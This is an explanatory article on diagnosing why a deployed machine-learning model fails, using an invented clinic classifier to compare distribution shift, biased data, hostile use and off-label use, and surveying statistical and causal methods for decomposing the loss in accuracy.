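# Attributing an AI failure: distribution shift, biased data, hostile use or scope creep

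## The four diagnoses and the terms they use

Failure attribution in artificial intelligence means tracing a system's wrong or harmful output to the conditions that produced it and to the people who controlled those conditions. To build most AI systems now in use, a developer collects past cases (the training data), fits a model to them, and releases a product that applies the fitted patterns to new cases. When the product fails, four explanations are common. The new cases may differ from the old ones (distribution shift). The training data may have been flawed from the beginning (biased data). Somebody may have attacked or abused the system (hostile use). Or people may have used it for something its developer never designed it for, often by small steps that nobody decided on (scope creep).

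The explanations overlap a good deal, and all four can fit the same figures exactly. A small invented example shows how.

### One drop in accuracy, told four ways

A company builds a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "ill" and "healthy". On test patients it is right for 95% of the younger ones and 75% of the older ones. The training data are 80% younger and 20% older, and with that mix the overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two rates:

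0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 75% = 76% + 15% = 91%

A clinic buys the product. Its patients are 30% younger and 70% older:

0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 75% = 28.5% + 52.5% = 81%

Errors rise from 90 to 190 per thousand patients, although the classifier's accuracy within each age group is unchanged. If w is the share of older patients, accuracy in percent is 95 − 20w. The ten-point drop is therefore the product of the classifier's 20-point lower accuracy on older patients and a 50-point difference in their share. Without either, there would be no drop.

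The company's engineer compares the two mixes and calls the problem distribution shift, meaning that the clientele changed. (Two narrower terms, covariate shift and subpopulation shift, also fit her account.) Evidence that the change came after the product arrived would support her diagnosis. For example, the clinic's appointment books might show four younger patients to every older one in the month the product arrived, then a rising share of older patients after a retirement complex opened nearby.

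The clinic's manager replies that the mix has been 30/70 for as long as he has worked there. In his view, nothing shifted and the company trained on the wrong patients. The appointment books can also help check his claim, if they go back to the months when the company gathered its data. So can the company's record of where its patients came from. If they came from a sports-medicine practice, for example, that would explain much of the difference between the training data and the clinic's patients.

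The company's lawyer then points to the product documentation, which specifies adults under sixty. In her view, the clinic used the classifier off-label, and the classifier has not failed, because it is still right 95% of the time on the people the company sold it for. Her case depends on the company having written the specification before the sale and given it to the clinic. A restriction would do little to support her case if the company added it after the first complaints or if the sales brochure contradicted it.

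A security officer offers the fourth diagnosis. She notices that most of the extra older patients came through a single broker, who earns a fee for every certificate of good health. Perhaps the broker had found out that the classifier misses illness in older people and steered them to it. The referral log alone cannot establish this, because a new retirement complex would produce much the same pattern. Evidence that the broker knew of the weakness and exploited it deliberately could establish it, such as a run of trial cases just before the surge or a message in which the broker describes the weakness.

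The facts that decide the diagnosis are in appointment books, contracts and correspondence, not in the accuracy figures, and the people who monitor a model's accuracy may never see them. Several of these facts can also be true at once. For example, the documentation may limit the product to younger adults while the clientele ages, and a broker may profit from both.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

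Statisticians describe such cases with two letters. The inputs are x: blood pressure, perhaps age, and whatever else the classifier receives. The outcome to predict is y. P(x) is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y) is how often each outcome does. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the chance of an outcome among cases with certain inputs, for instance the share of patients with a given blood pressure who are ill. P(x|y) runs in the other direction and gives, among the ill, the share who have that blood pressure. The joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination occurs, splits up in two ways:

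P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

The training distribution is the population of cases from which the developer drew the training data, and the deployment distribution is the population of cases that arrive in use. Distribution shift is any difference between them. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define it as a difference between the joint distributions in training and in use, and recommend the name "dataset shift". Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that the joint distribution can be written as a product of two factors, and that in the simple kinds of shift one factor changes while the other stays the same.

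In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. The frequency of outcomes, P(y), may also change if the inputs that become more common tend to go with a certain outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes "pure" covariate shift, where P(y) stays the same, from "mixed" covariate shift, where it changes.

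In *label shift*, the frequency of the outcomes, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(x|y), stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of pneumonia, which is much more common in flu season but has the same symptoms. To use made-up numbers, suppose 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it have a certain cough. If 5% of all patients have pneumonia, about 30% of those who cough have it (0.04 out of 0.135). If flu season raises the 5% to 20%, about 67% of those who cough have it (0.16 out of 0.24). A classifier fitted to the quiet months would predict that a coughing patient doesn't have pneumonia, and in flu season it would be wrong for about two thirds of coughing patients.

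*Concept drift*, or concept shift, is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. In the textbook case, P(x) stays constant. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that radiologists would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and that, after 2020, they might label COVID-19. The change can also be only in a definition, as in Kouw and Loog's example of a hospital that begins to count more conditions as "complications". The right answer then changes for patients who are no different from last year's. Concept drift is the hardest of the simple shifts to deal with, because the new relation can't be learned from inputs alone and someone has to supply newly labelled cases.

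*Subpopulation shift* is a change in the proportions of known groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test datasets for shifts that occur in practice, includes satellite images from several regions of the world. Every region may appear in both training and use, but in different proportions. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, Σ αP, and the deployment distribution as the same sum with new weights, Σ βP. In the clinic example, α is (0.8, 0.2) and β is (0.3, 0.7). A model can score well overall while failing on a small group. One chest X-ray dataset that Yang and colleagues use has 88.5% of its training images in the largest group and 0.2% in the smallest, so a model could be wrong on every image in the smallest group and lose only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues also count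 the extreme case, in which a group is absent from the training data, as subpopulation shift.

The clinic has a subpopulation shift. Whether it also has a covariate shift depends on whether the developer included the patient's age among the classifier's inputs. For example, a blood pressure reading might be equally common in younger and older patients, with 10% of the younger patients who have it being ill and 40% of the older ones. If age is an input, both percentages hold in the training data and at the clinic, so P(y|x) is unchanged and covariate shift is the right term. If age is missing, 16% of the training cases with that reading are ill, compared with 31% of the clinic's cases. P(y|x) has then changed, which is concept drift by definition, even though patients' bodies work the same way.

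Authors also use the names differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory definitions of covariate shift and wrote their paper to clear up the confusion. Their formal definition of label shift, which they call prior probability shift, holds P(x|y) constant, but their closing summary holds P(y|x) constant instead. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) also holds P(y|x) constant. This cannot be right in general, because in the pneumonia example a rise in P(y) alone moved P(y|x) from 30% to 67%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out an exception, which is that covariate shift and label shift can both hold when the input determines the label with certainty. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses "label shift" for any change in P(y|x), which most other authors call concept shift. *Factorizable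 joint shift revisited* (2026) lists further synonyms, such as "population drift" for covariate shift and "target shift" for label shift. Because usage varies this much, a reader of a failure report should check the symbols before trusting the name.

### Wrong people in the data, or wrong answers

Data are unrepresentative if they don't match the intended population as it was when the developer collected the data. Kouw and Loog imagine a survey on whether a city is overpopulated, with interviewers standing in the main square. The interviewers mostly meet people who live in the crowded centre, so they hear "yes" too often. If the clinic's manager is right, the company did something similar. Its collection method must have picked up younger patients at more than nine times the rate of older ones to turn a population that was 30% younger and 70% older into a sample that was 80% younger and 20%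 older.

The survey is meant to illustrate covariate shift, where the two diagnoses overlap. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as occurring when the training sample is biased. Moreno-Torres and colleagues object that biased selection can cause a shift but is not itself one. Their distinction has some practical use, because selection and shift do not always occur together. Losing a random tenth of the records is a selection, but it causes no shift. And some differences between training data and patients cannot come from selection. If the training data include children and the clinic has never treated any, no sampling of the clinic's patients could have produced those data. In the 80/20 example, both explanations remain possible.

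Label bias is a different flaw, in which the recorded answers systematically misstate what the system is meant to predict, even if the data covers the right patients. Suppose the doctors whose diagnoses went into the training data tended to attribute older patients' complaints to age. The records would then list many ill people as healthy, and the classifier would repeat the doctors' mistake. If the company also tested the product against diagnoses by the same doctors, the 75% figure for older patients measures agreement with those doctors and is weak evidence of how well the product detects illness. Adding more older patients from the same records would make the sample more representative but would not reduce the label bias.

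### Attack, abuse and use outside the purpose

Hostile use is deliberate action to make a system fail or do harm. An *adversarial input* is an input that someone chooses in order to make a finished system err during use. *Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data the system learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, defines these terms a little differently. Its glossary requires an adversarial example to be a *modified* sample, which would exclude the broker's inputs because he only picked which real patients to send. The report also counts tampering with the training process, not just the data, as poisoning.

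Label flipping is a form of poisoning in which the attacker can change only the training labels. The resulting data may be indistinguishable from data with label bias. If a few hundred ill patients are marked "healthy", the records look the same whether a saboteur or a careless doctor marked them, and the difference is that person's intent.

*Malicious misuse* requires no error by the system. For example, someone can use a chatbot that works well to write a persuasive fraud letter. Often the person must first get around the owner's restrictions, a step that Vassilev and colleagues call "misuse enablement". Their report leaves aside failures that occur without an adversary, including ordinary inaccuracy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, writing from a statistical perspective, list the adversary among the causes of shift and say that an adversary can cause any kind of shift. A spam campaign that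 gets past a filter may therefore be called a shift in one literature and an attack in the other, even when the facts are not in dispute.

Intent also separates hostile use from the last diagnosis, scope creep. A system's *intended purpose* is the use, users and conditions its developer specifies for it (legal texts have their own wording). *Off-label use*, a term from medicine, is use outside that purpose without intent to harm. Deployers often arrive at off-label use through scope creep. For example, the clinic runs the classifier on patients under sixty, then on a few older ones when the waiting room is full, and a year later on everybody.

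Some off-label use is also *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means that the developer should have expected it from ordinary human behaviour. "Misuse" does not imply malice here. If the entry screen accepts any age, the company should expect that a busy nurse will eventually type in 74. A vet who tries the product on a dog is also using it off-label, but few people would say that the company should have expected this. The lawyer's argument from the documentation is much stronger in the vet's case than in the nurse's.

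### Incidents, contributing factors and the parties

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the intergovernmental OECD, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities or the environment, or it may be a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of rights. The paper calls an event a hazard if it has not caused harm but plausibly could. The clinic's fall in accuracy to 81% is therefore a hazard, and would become an incident if a missed illness harmed someone.

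A *contributing factor* is a condition without which an incident would have been less likely or less severe. The test is to change one condition and work out the result. If older patients were again 20% of the clinic's patients, its accuracy would be 91%. If the classifier were as accurate on older patients as on younger ones, the clinic's accuracy would be 95% whatever the age mix. Both the age mix and the accuracy gap are therefore contributing factors, and an explanation that includes only one of them is incomplete. An *attribution* is the claim that certain factors contributed to an incident, usually together with a claim about who is accountable for each.

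The reporting form that Perset and colleagues propose lets the person filling it in tick "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error" for the same event. It also has separate boxes for a link to the training data and for use in an unintended or wrongful way. In some places the form is not specific enough for attribution. Overreliance and intentional misuse share one option, although the first is a mistake and the second may be a crime.

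Some failures fit none of the four diagnoses. In a *pipeline fault*, an error in software, configuration or a data feed produces what looks like a distribution shift. If an update at the clinic starts sending weights in pounds when the training data used kilograms, P(x) appears to jump even though the patients haven't changed. Such a fault would normally reduce accuracy within each age group, so the steady rates in both groups in the example are evidence against it.

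The parties are the same throughout. The *developer*, here the company, builds and trains the system and specifies its purpose. The *deployer*, here the clinic, puts it into service. The *user*, such as the nurse at the screen, operates it or acts on its output. The *attacker*, if there is one, tries to make it fail or do harm. Patients are affected parties and may never know that a classifier was involved. One party can fill two roles. A hospital that trains its own model is both developer and deployer, and an attacker is often a user with an ordinary account.

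The diagnosis tends to determine what people repair and who repairs it. If the clinic accepts the engineer's account, somebody has to watch the patient mix and update the model as it changes. Under the manager's account, the company has to collect the data it should have had at the start, presumably at its own expense. Under the lawyer's, the company has nothing to fix, and the clinic has to stop using the product on people over sixty. The security officer would cut off the broker. It is debatable how far the remedy depends on the diagnosis, but a wrong diagnosis can waste the effort. For example, if 70% of the clinic's patients were older all along, blocking the broker will leave accuracy at 81%.

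## The statistical view: any difference between training and deployment data is shift

The clinic's engineer and manager disagree about when the patients became older than the people in the company's data. On the statistical view, the problem is distribution shift whoever is right, because the definition does not depend on how the difference arose. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) opens with an email filter that took years to develop while spam was changing. The book lists biased experimental design as one cause of such mismatches, along with conditions of use that nobody could reproduce at training time, so it treats flawed data collection as a source of shift rather than a rival explanation.

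### What the category includes

Amos Storkey wrote the book's first chapter. Storkey lists six kinds of shift and ties each to a causal diagram. Covariate shift and label shift are on the list, and the other four show how wide the category is:

- *Sample selection bias* arises when the chance that a case enters the training data depends on its outcome. Street surveys carry this risk because they tend to miss people with poor mobility.
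- *Imbalanced data* are a shift that developers create on purpose. Loan defaults are rare, so a developer may discard most records of repaid loans in order to train on equal numbers of both.
- *Domain shift* is a change in measurement. A switch from kilograms to pounds would count, so even a pipeline fault can fall under shift in this broad sense.
- *Source component shift* is a change in how much each of several sources contributes to the data, as with the clinic's younger and older patients.

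Moreno-Torres and colleagues count biased selection as a cause of shift instead. Their other main cause is a *non-stationary environment*, meaning that training and use differ in time or place. They also work out which kinds of selection can lead to which shifts. If a case's chance of entering the training data depends only on its inputs, as with recruitment at the sports-medicine practice, the result can be covariate shift. If the chance depends only on the outcome, as when a research hospital collects extra confirmed cases of a disease, the result can be label shift. Selection that depends on both can produce any of the simple shifts, including concept drift.

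Moreno-Torres and colleagues also count attackers among the causes of shift. They discuss spam filtering and network intrusion detection under non-stationary environments but list adversarial environments separately in their closing remarks, so the paper is not quite consistent about whether an attacker is a kind of changing environment or a separate cause.

On this view, all four accounts of the clinic are compatible. The manager blames a badly chosen training sample, the engineer an ageing clientele and the security officer a broker, and any of these could have caused the same shift. The off-label use that the lawyer points to is also a shift, since patients over sixty are more common at the clinic than in the company's data.

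### Why the history might not matter

A classifier's average error depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how often the classifier is wrong on that kind. At the clinic, the age mix and the two error rates give 19%, and the calculation doesn't involve the retirement complex or the broker. Two clinics with the same joint distribution of inputs and outcomes would get the same error from this classifier, and the same replacement would be best for both. An engineer who wants fewer errors next month therefore needs to know which part of the distribution changed, but not why, at least if the distribution then stays the same.

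What the engineer should do depends partly on which part of the distribution changed. Storkey imagines a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their recent smoking. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke. This changes P(x), the distribution of smoking levels, but one person's risk does not depend on how much others smoke (ignoring passive smoking, as Storkey does). If the model had the right risk for every level of smoking, it needs no repair. If it was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, the ban may move people to a part of the curve where the line fits badly. If the risk at a given level of smoking had changed, the engineer would need new records.

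In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues left a large gap in this programme by setting aside cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together. They thought such cases were rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. More recent work assumes that most real shifts combine both changes and tries to measure how much each contributes.

### DISDE: splitting a rise in error into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"). Both the mix of inputs and the model's error rate on a given input can differ between training and use. To measure the effect of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, an analyst would compare the two error rates on the same input, which is only possible for inputs that occur in both settings. If a clinic's model was trained on data with nobody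 over ninety, for example, there is no training error rate for that age group to compare with the clinic's.

Cai and colleagues therefore make the comparison on a *shared distribution*, an artificial mix that gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to one. If either p(x) or q(x) is close to zero, s(x) is too.

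Nobody has a sample from this artificial mix, so the analyst builds one by weighting the real cases. The steps are:

1. Pool the inputs from training and from use, and train a second model, the *auxiliary domain classifier*, to predict which of the two each case came from. This step needs no outcomes.
2. Weight each training case by the estimated probability that it came from use, q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and each case from use by the probability that it came from training, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Cases that the domain classifier cannot place with confidence are the shared ones. If the pool holds unequal numbers from the two sides, the weights need a correction.
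3. Compute four average errors: on the training data, on the weighted training data, on the weighted data from use, and on the data from use. This step needs outcomes from both sides.
4. Subtract each average from the next.

The first difference is the effect of moving from the training mix to the shared mix. It is large if cases that were already hard in training are more common in use. The second is the effect of changing only the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the shared mix held fixed. The third is the effect of moving from the shared mix to the mix in use. It is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training. The three differences always add up to the total change in error.

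In the clinic example, suppose the error on older patients has also risen, from 25% in the company's tests to 35% at the clinic, while the error on younger patients is still 5%. Total error rises 17 points, from 9% to 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 35% = 26%. If the domain classifier uses only the age group, then in a pool with equal numbers of patients from the training data and the clinic, a younger patient has a 0.3/1.1 = 27.3% chance of coming from the clinic and an older one a 0.7/0.9 = 77.8% chance. Weighting the training mix by these chances gives 0.80 × 0.273 = 0.218 for younger patients and 0.20 × 0.778 = 0.156 for older ones. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the shared mix is 58.4% younger and 41.6% older.

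| Mix of patients (younger/older) | Error rates by age | Average error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (80/20) | Training | 9.0% | |
| Shared (58/42) | Training | 13.3% | +4.3 |
| Shared (58/42) | Clinic | 17.5% | +4.2 |
| Clinic (30/70) | Clinic | 26.0% | +8.5 |

About 12.8 of the 17 points therefore come from the age mix and 4.2 from worse results on patients of the same age. How the age-mix points are divided between the two age-mix figures is partly a matter of convention, and Cai and colleagues advise treating the two as qualitatively similar. One of the other formulas they mention for the shared distribution takes the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which here gives a 60/40 mix and a split of 4, 4 and 9 points. The figures change slightly but the diagnosis stays the same, consistent with their finding that the choice of formula makes little difference in practice.

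Because the domain classifier used only age, the 4.2 points include everything else that changed within the age groups, which could be a new disease, a different standard of diagnosis or a scale that reports in pounds. Cai and colleagues let the analyst use any recorded variable in place of x, so what "the relation changed" means depends on which variable the analyst chooses.

Their main experiment has the same feature. They trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and tested it on people in Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 0.78 points of the loss to harder cases found in both states, 6.29 to a changed relation between inputs and employment, and 1.35 to kinds of people uncommon in West Virginia. (These add up to 8.42 rather than 9 because the accuracies are rounded.) The 6.29 has a standard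 error of about one point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.78 is no larger than its own uncertainty.

Cai and colleagues had created this shift by leaving education out of the inputs. Marylanders tend to be better educated than West Virginians, and education affects employment, so people who looked identical in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. After the researchers added education to the West Virginia records and retrained, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, with no training data from Maryland. But they already knew which column was missing. An analyst with only the decomposition would know that the relation had changed and would still have to work out that education was the reason.

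In two further tests with biased samples, DISDE correctly attributed nearly all of the loss on the general population to the mix of inputs. In the extreme test, the training data contained nobody over 25, and DISDE attributed 17.21 points to cases rare in training and almost nothing to the other two terms. In the milder test, young people were only over-represented, and DISDE attributed 5.15 points to cases rare in training, 2.03 to harder shared cases and 0.27 to a changed relation.

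DISDE can compare only two distributions at a time. It works only for measures that are averages over cases, which rules out, for example, the error on the worst-served group. If the training and deployment data share no inputs, the decomposition is invalid.

### Finer splits: Shapley values and sparse corrections

DISDE treats all the inputs as one block. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) splits the loss further using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players according to what each one adds. Here the players are parts of the distribution, such as the distribution of age or the distribution of vital signs at a given age. The value of a group of players is the change in error when only those parts switch from their training version to their deployment version. A part's share is its average effect over all the orders in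 which the parts could switch.

The clinic example has two players, the age mix and the error rates. Error is 9% if neither switches, 19% if only the age mix does, 11% if only the error rates do (0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 35%), and 26% if both do. The age mix adds 10 points if it switches first and 15 if it switches second, so its share is the average, 12.5 points. The error rates add 2 points if they switch first and 7 if they switch second, so their share is 4.5. DISDE gave 12.8 and 4.2. The two methods disagree slightly because the ageing clientele and the worse results on older patients add more error together than the sum of what each adds alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the extra error.

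No clinic has the new age mix and the old error rates, so Zhang and colleagues simulate one by reweighting the training cases, again using classifiers that tell the two sources apart. They tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They had removed some of the older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, got worse by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern data alone, which the researchers limited to 250 cases.

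The finer split depends on stronger assumptions. Zhang and colleagues require the analyst to supply a causal graph of the variables, and they assume that every relevant variable is recorded. They criticise DISDE for separating only P(x) from P(y|x). Cai and colleagues object in turn that the Shapley method does not handle inputs that are common in one dataset and rare or missing in the other.

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, concentrate on changes in P(y|x) and try to name the inputs involved, without a causal graph. Their method, SGShift, keeps the old model fixed and uses labelled cases from the new setting to learn a correction on top of it. A penalty on the size of the correction pushes most of its coefficients to zero:

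new prediction = old model's prediction + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

The predictions are on a scale that suits the outcome, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no answer. The method flags inputs whose δ remains nonzero as possible sources of the shift. If older patients at the clinic had become more likely to be ill than the classifier predicts, the correction might be a single age term that raises their scores. One variant, SGShift-K, gives every input a synthetic copy with no connection of its own to the outcome. It flags an input only if that input contributes clearly more to the correction than its copy does, which limits false positives.

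Lyu and colleagues tested this on three medical datasets in which they had simulated the shift and so knew which inputs it affected. When only a few inputs had shifted, SGShift-K ranked a shifted input above an unshifted one 86% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and on how well the model matched the simulation. The best of three other methods did so 76% to 83% of the time. On real COVID-19 records from before and after the Omicron variant, the top-ranked input was respiratory failure, which had become less strongly associated with hospital admission. This agrees with separate evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less. Lyu and colleagues note that the method finds differences in prediction and is not designed to find biological causes.

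### Which part changes most often

Lyu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tabular data (rows and columns) by Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong. According to their summary, the study documents changes in P(y|x) as the "primary contributor" to lost performance across a wide range of real shifts. This ranks the changes by importance but doesn't give the share of cases they account for.

Lyu and colleagues found that, on the unsimulated versions of their medical datasets, reweighting the cases to correct for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the lost performance, while SGShift recovered 90% with fewer than a third of the inputs. They conclude that covariate or label shift alone cannot explain the losses. But they suspect that their samples were too small for reweighting to work well, which makes its failure weaker evidence. They also corrected 87 models that had lost accuracy on income data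 from another US state, but they had picked these models as cases of concept shift, so the 87 successes don't show how common concept shift is.

In image data, changes in P(x) can matter more. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals, most of the loss between hospitals came from P(x). One plausible reason is that pathologists label an image from what it shows, so the input contains nearly everything that determines the label, whereas a census table leaves out a great deal. As the West Virginia case showed, a missing column can turn a difference in the mix of people into a change in P(y|x). The dominance of P(y|x) in tabular data may therefore partly reflect what the tables omit.

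### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The main objection to the statistical view is that the available evidence often can't identify the kind of shift. People who monitor a deployed model often have only its inputs, which are immediately available and easy to collect, because outcomes arrive late or never. An invented example shows why inputs alone can't identify the kind of shift.

Suppose half of the cases in a training set have a disease, perhaps because the developer balanced the data. A test is positive in 80% of the diseased cases and 20% of the healthy ones, so half of all the tests are positive. What has changed if 68% are positive in use?

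If the change is label shift, only the prevalence, π, has changed, and the test's error rates among diseased and healthy people are the same as before. Then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.68, so π = 80%. Among 100 people, 32 test negative and 16 of those are ill, so the risk of disease after a negative test is 50%.

Under covariate shift, the risk after each test result is the same as in training, 80% after a positive and 20% after a negative. The prevalence is then 0.68 × 80% + 0.32 × 20% = 60.8%.

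| | Training | In use, if label shift | In use, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| Prevalence | 50% | 80% | 60.8% |
| Risk after a positive test | 80% | 94.1% | 80% |
| Risk after a negative test | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Share of correct test results | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The unlabelled data consist of the first row only, and both explanations fit it exactly. A doctor who sends home everyone with a negative test would send home 160 ill people per thousand under label shift and 64 under covariate shift. Testing more people would not show which explanation is right, because it would only make the estimate of 68% more precise. If neither assumption holds and P(y|x) can change freely, the same 68% is compatible with any prevalence from 0 to 100%.

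*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes the general point with a more extreme case. If the inputs in use have exactly the same distribution as in training, an analyst without labels would report no change, even though the outcomes that go with those inputs could be anything.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out a type of shift. Under pure label shift, the share of positive tests must lie between 20% (if nobody is ill) and 80% (if everybody is), so a share of 90% would rule it out. No share of positive tests could rule out covariate shift, which allows any mix of inputs.

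Chen and colleagues propose a partial solution, which they call *sparse joint shift*. The outcomes and a few of the inputs may change together, but the remaining inputs must keep the same distribution for any given combination of the outcome and the changed inputs. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave. Over two years the rate of departures rises in some states and falls in others, while the customers who leave within a state look much as they did before. If the stable inputs differ enough between the outcomes, their distribution in the unlabelled data is enough to identify the whole shift. At most half of the inputs can change in this way. When the only input is a single test, as in the earlier example, this limit allows only label shift.

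On datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the error in estimating a model's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. But it assumes that the other inputs were stable. Unlabelled data can refute this assumption but not confirm it, so the analyst has to know from another source that it holds.

### Labels on a modest sample, and where they run out

A defender of the statistical view can answer that the analyst should get some labels. DISDE, the method from Cai and colleagues, already assumes that the analyst has enough labelled cases from the new setting to evaluate a model but too few to train one.

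In the disease example, a small sample is enough to tell label shift from covariate shift. Suppose the clinic follows up 50 people with negative tests, which means testing about 156. Under label shift, 25 of them should be ill, and under covariate shift, 10. Chance would typically move either number by only three or four, so a count of 17 or 18 would suggest that neither pure case holds. The clinic has to sort the labels by test result, because overall accuracy is 80% in all three columns of the table and a spot check of accuracy alone would show nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a shift in the inputs and a shift in the outcomes raise a model's squared error by exactly the same amount.

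Answering more detailed questions requires more labels. In the SGShift simulations on hospital costs, 100 labelled cases from the new setting were enough to find over half of the shifted inputs, and 500 to find over 85%, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Many hospitals can label that many cases, but this is probably not feasible for a small clinic or a rare disease.

Sometimes the right labels do not exist. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Moreno-Torres and colleagues point out that the bank still has their application forms, so it can model who was likely to be accepted and give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. But if the bank rejects everyone below a certain score, there are no such applicants and the usual correction fails. Medicine has the same problem when doctors send only patients with positive tests for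 a biopsy. Nobody then measures the risk after a negative test, on which the two diagnoses differ most.

Labels can also come too late. In Storkey's smoking example, the outcome is lung cancer within five years, so the labels for this year's patients won't be complete for five years. Even then, they may have the same label bias as the training data.

Choosing where to collect labels can also mislead. Storkey describes a health programme that picks the regions with the highest rates of an illness, intervenes there, and later finds lower rates. Extreme rates are partly due to chance, so they would probably have fallen even if the intervention did nothing. Similarly, an operator who investigates a model only after its worst month may credit a repair with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

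Even perfect labels from today's patients would not settle the clinic's original dispute, because DISDE's split of 12.8 and 4.2 points would be the same however the older patients came to be there. The engineer could start work on the model, but the company and the clinic would still not know which of them should pay for that work, or whether the patient mix is likely to change again next year.

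## The causal view: what matters is how the difference arose

Supporters of the causal view name a failure after the process that produced it, even if another process would have produced the same figures. They do this partly because the process affects how long a repair will last. A retrained classifier may be out of date within a few years if the clientele is ageing, but a single retraining could be enough if the company had simply recruited the wrong patients and now uses the right ones.

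How the difference arose can matter even to an engineer who only wants fewer errors next month, because label bias in the clinic's records would distort her error count.

### Selection diagrams and five kinds of shift

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) draw the process as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. X is the image, Y is the label the model has to predict, and Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. An image is an imperfect measurement of anatomy, so an arrow runs from Z to X.

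The position of Y in the causal diagram depends on how the label was produced. The test is whether Y would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour on a scan would change, so the image causes the label (Z → X → Y), and Castro and colleagues call the task *causal*. A biopsy result would not change, because the disease causes the appearance (Y → Z → X), and the task is *anticausal*. For the same photographs of moles, predicting the biopsy result is anticausal, but predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is causal.

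A *selection diagram* adds a marker, D, for the setting: 0 for training and 1 for use. An arrow from D to a variable means that the mechanism behind that variable differs between the two settings. Each chain of causes splits the joint distribution into three factors:

causal task: P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x|z) P(y|x)

anticausal task: P(x, y, z) = P(y) P(z|y) P(x|z)

Since P(x|z) appears in both, D can point to five factors, and Castro and colleagues name a kind of shift after each. They call the match with the ordinary terms rough.

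| Kind of shift | What changes | Task | Ordinary term | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(z) | Causal | Covariate shift | Patients' ages or diets |
| Annotation | P(y\|x) | Causal | Concept drift | Grading policy, annotators' experience |
| Prevalence | P(y) | Anticausal | Label shift | Share of patients who are ill |
| Manifestation | P(z\|y) | Anticausal | Conditional shift | How the disease alters the anatomy |
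| Acquisition | P(x\|z) | Either | Domain shift | Scanner, resolution, protocol |

A purely statistical label can cover both population shift and acquisition shift. Suppose a program outlines brain tumours, and the scans from a new hospital show smaller brains than the training scans. The patients may be older, since brains shrink with age (population shift), or the scanner's length scale may be 5% off (acquisition shift). Radiologists draw the outlines on the image either way, so P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not, and both are covariate shift. Even labelled cases might not be enough to tell the two apart.

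The remedies differ, though. Rescaling the images would correct a scanner error, but if the difference arose because the patients are older, it would erase a real feature of their anatomy. If nobody notices a faulty scale, every outline will still fit its image, but the tumour volumes that doctors calculate from the outlines will be about 14% too small (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). Scanning one person on both machines would show whether the scanner is the cause.

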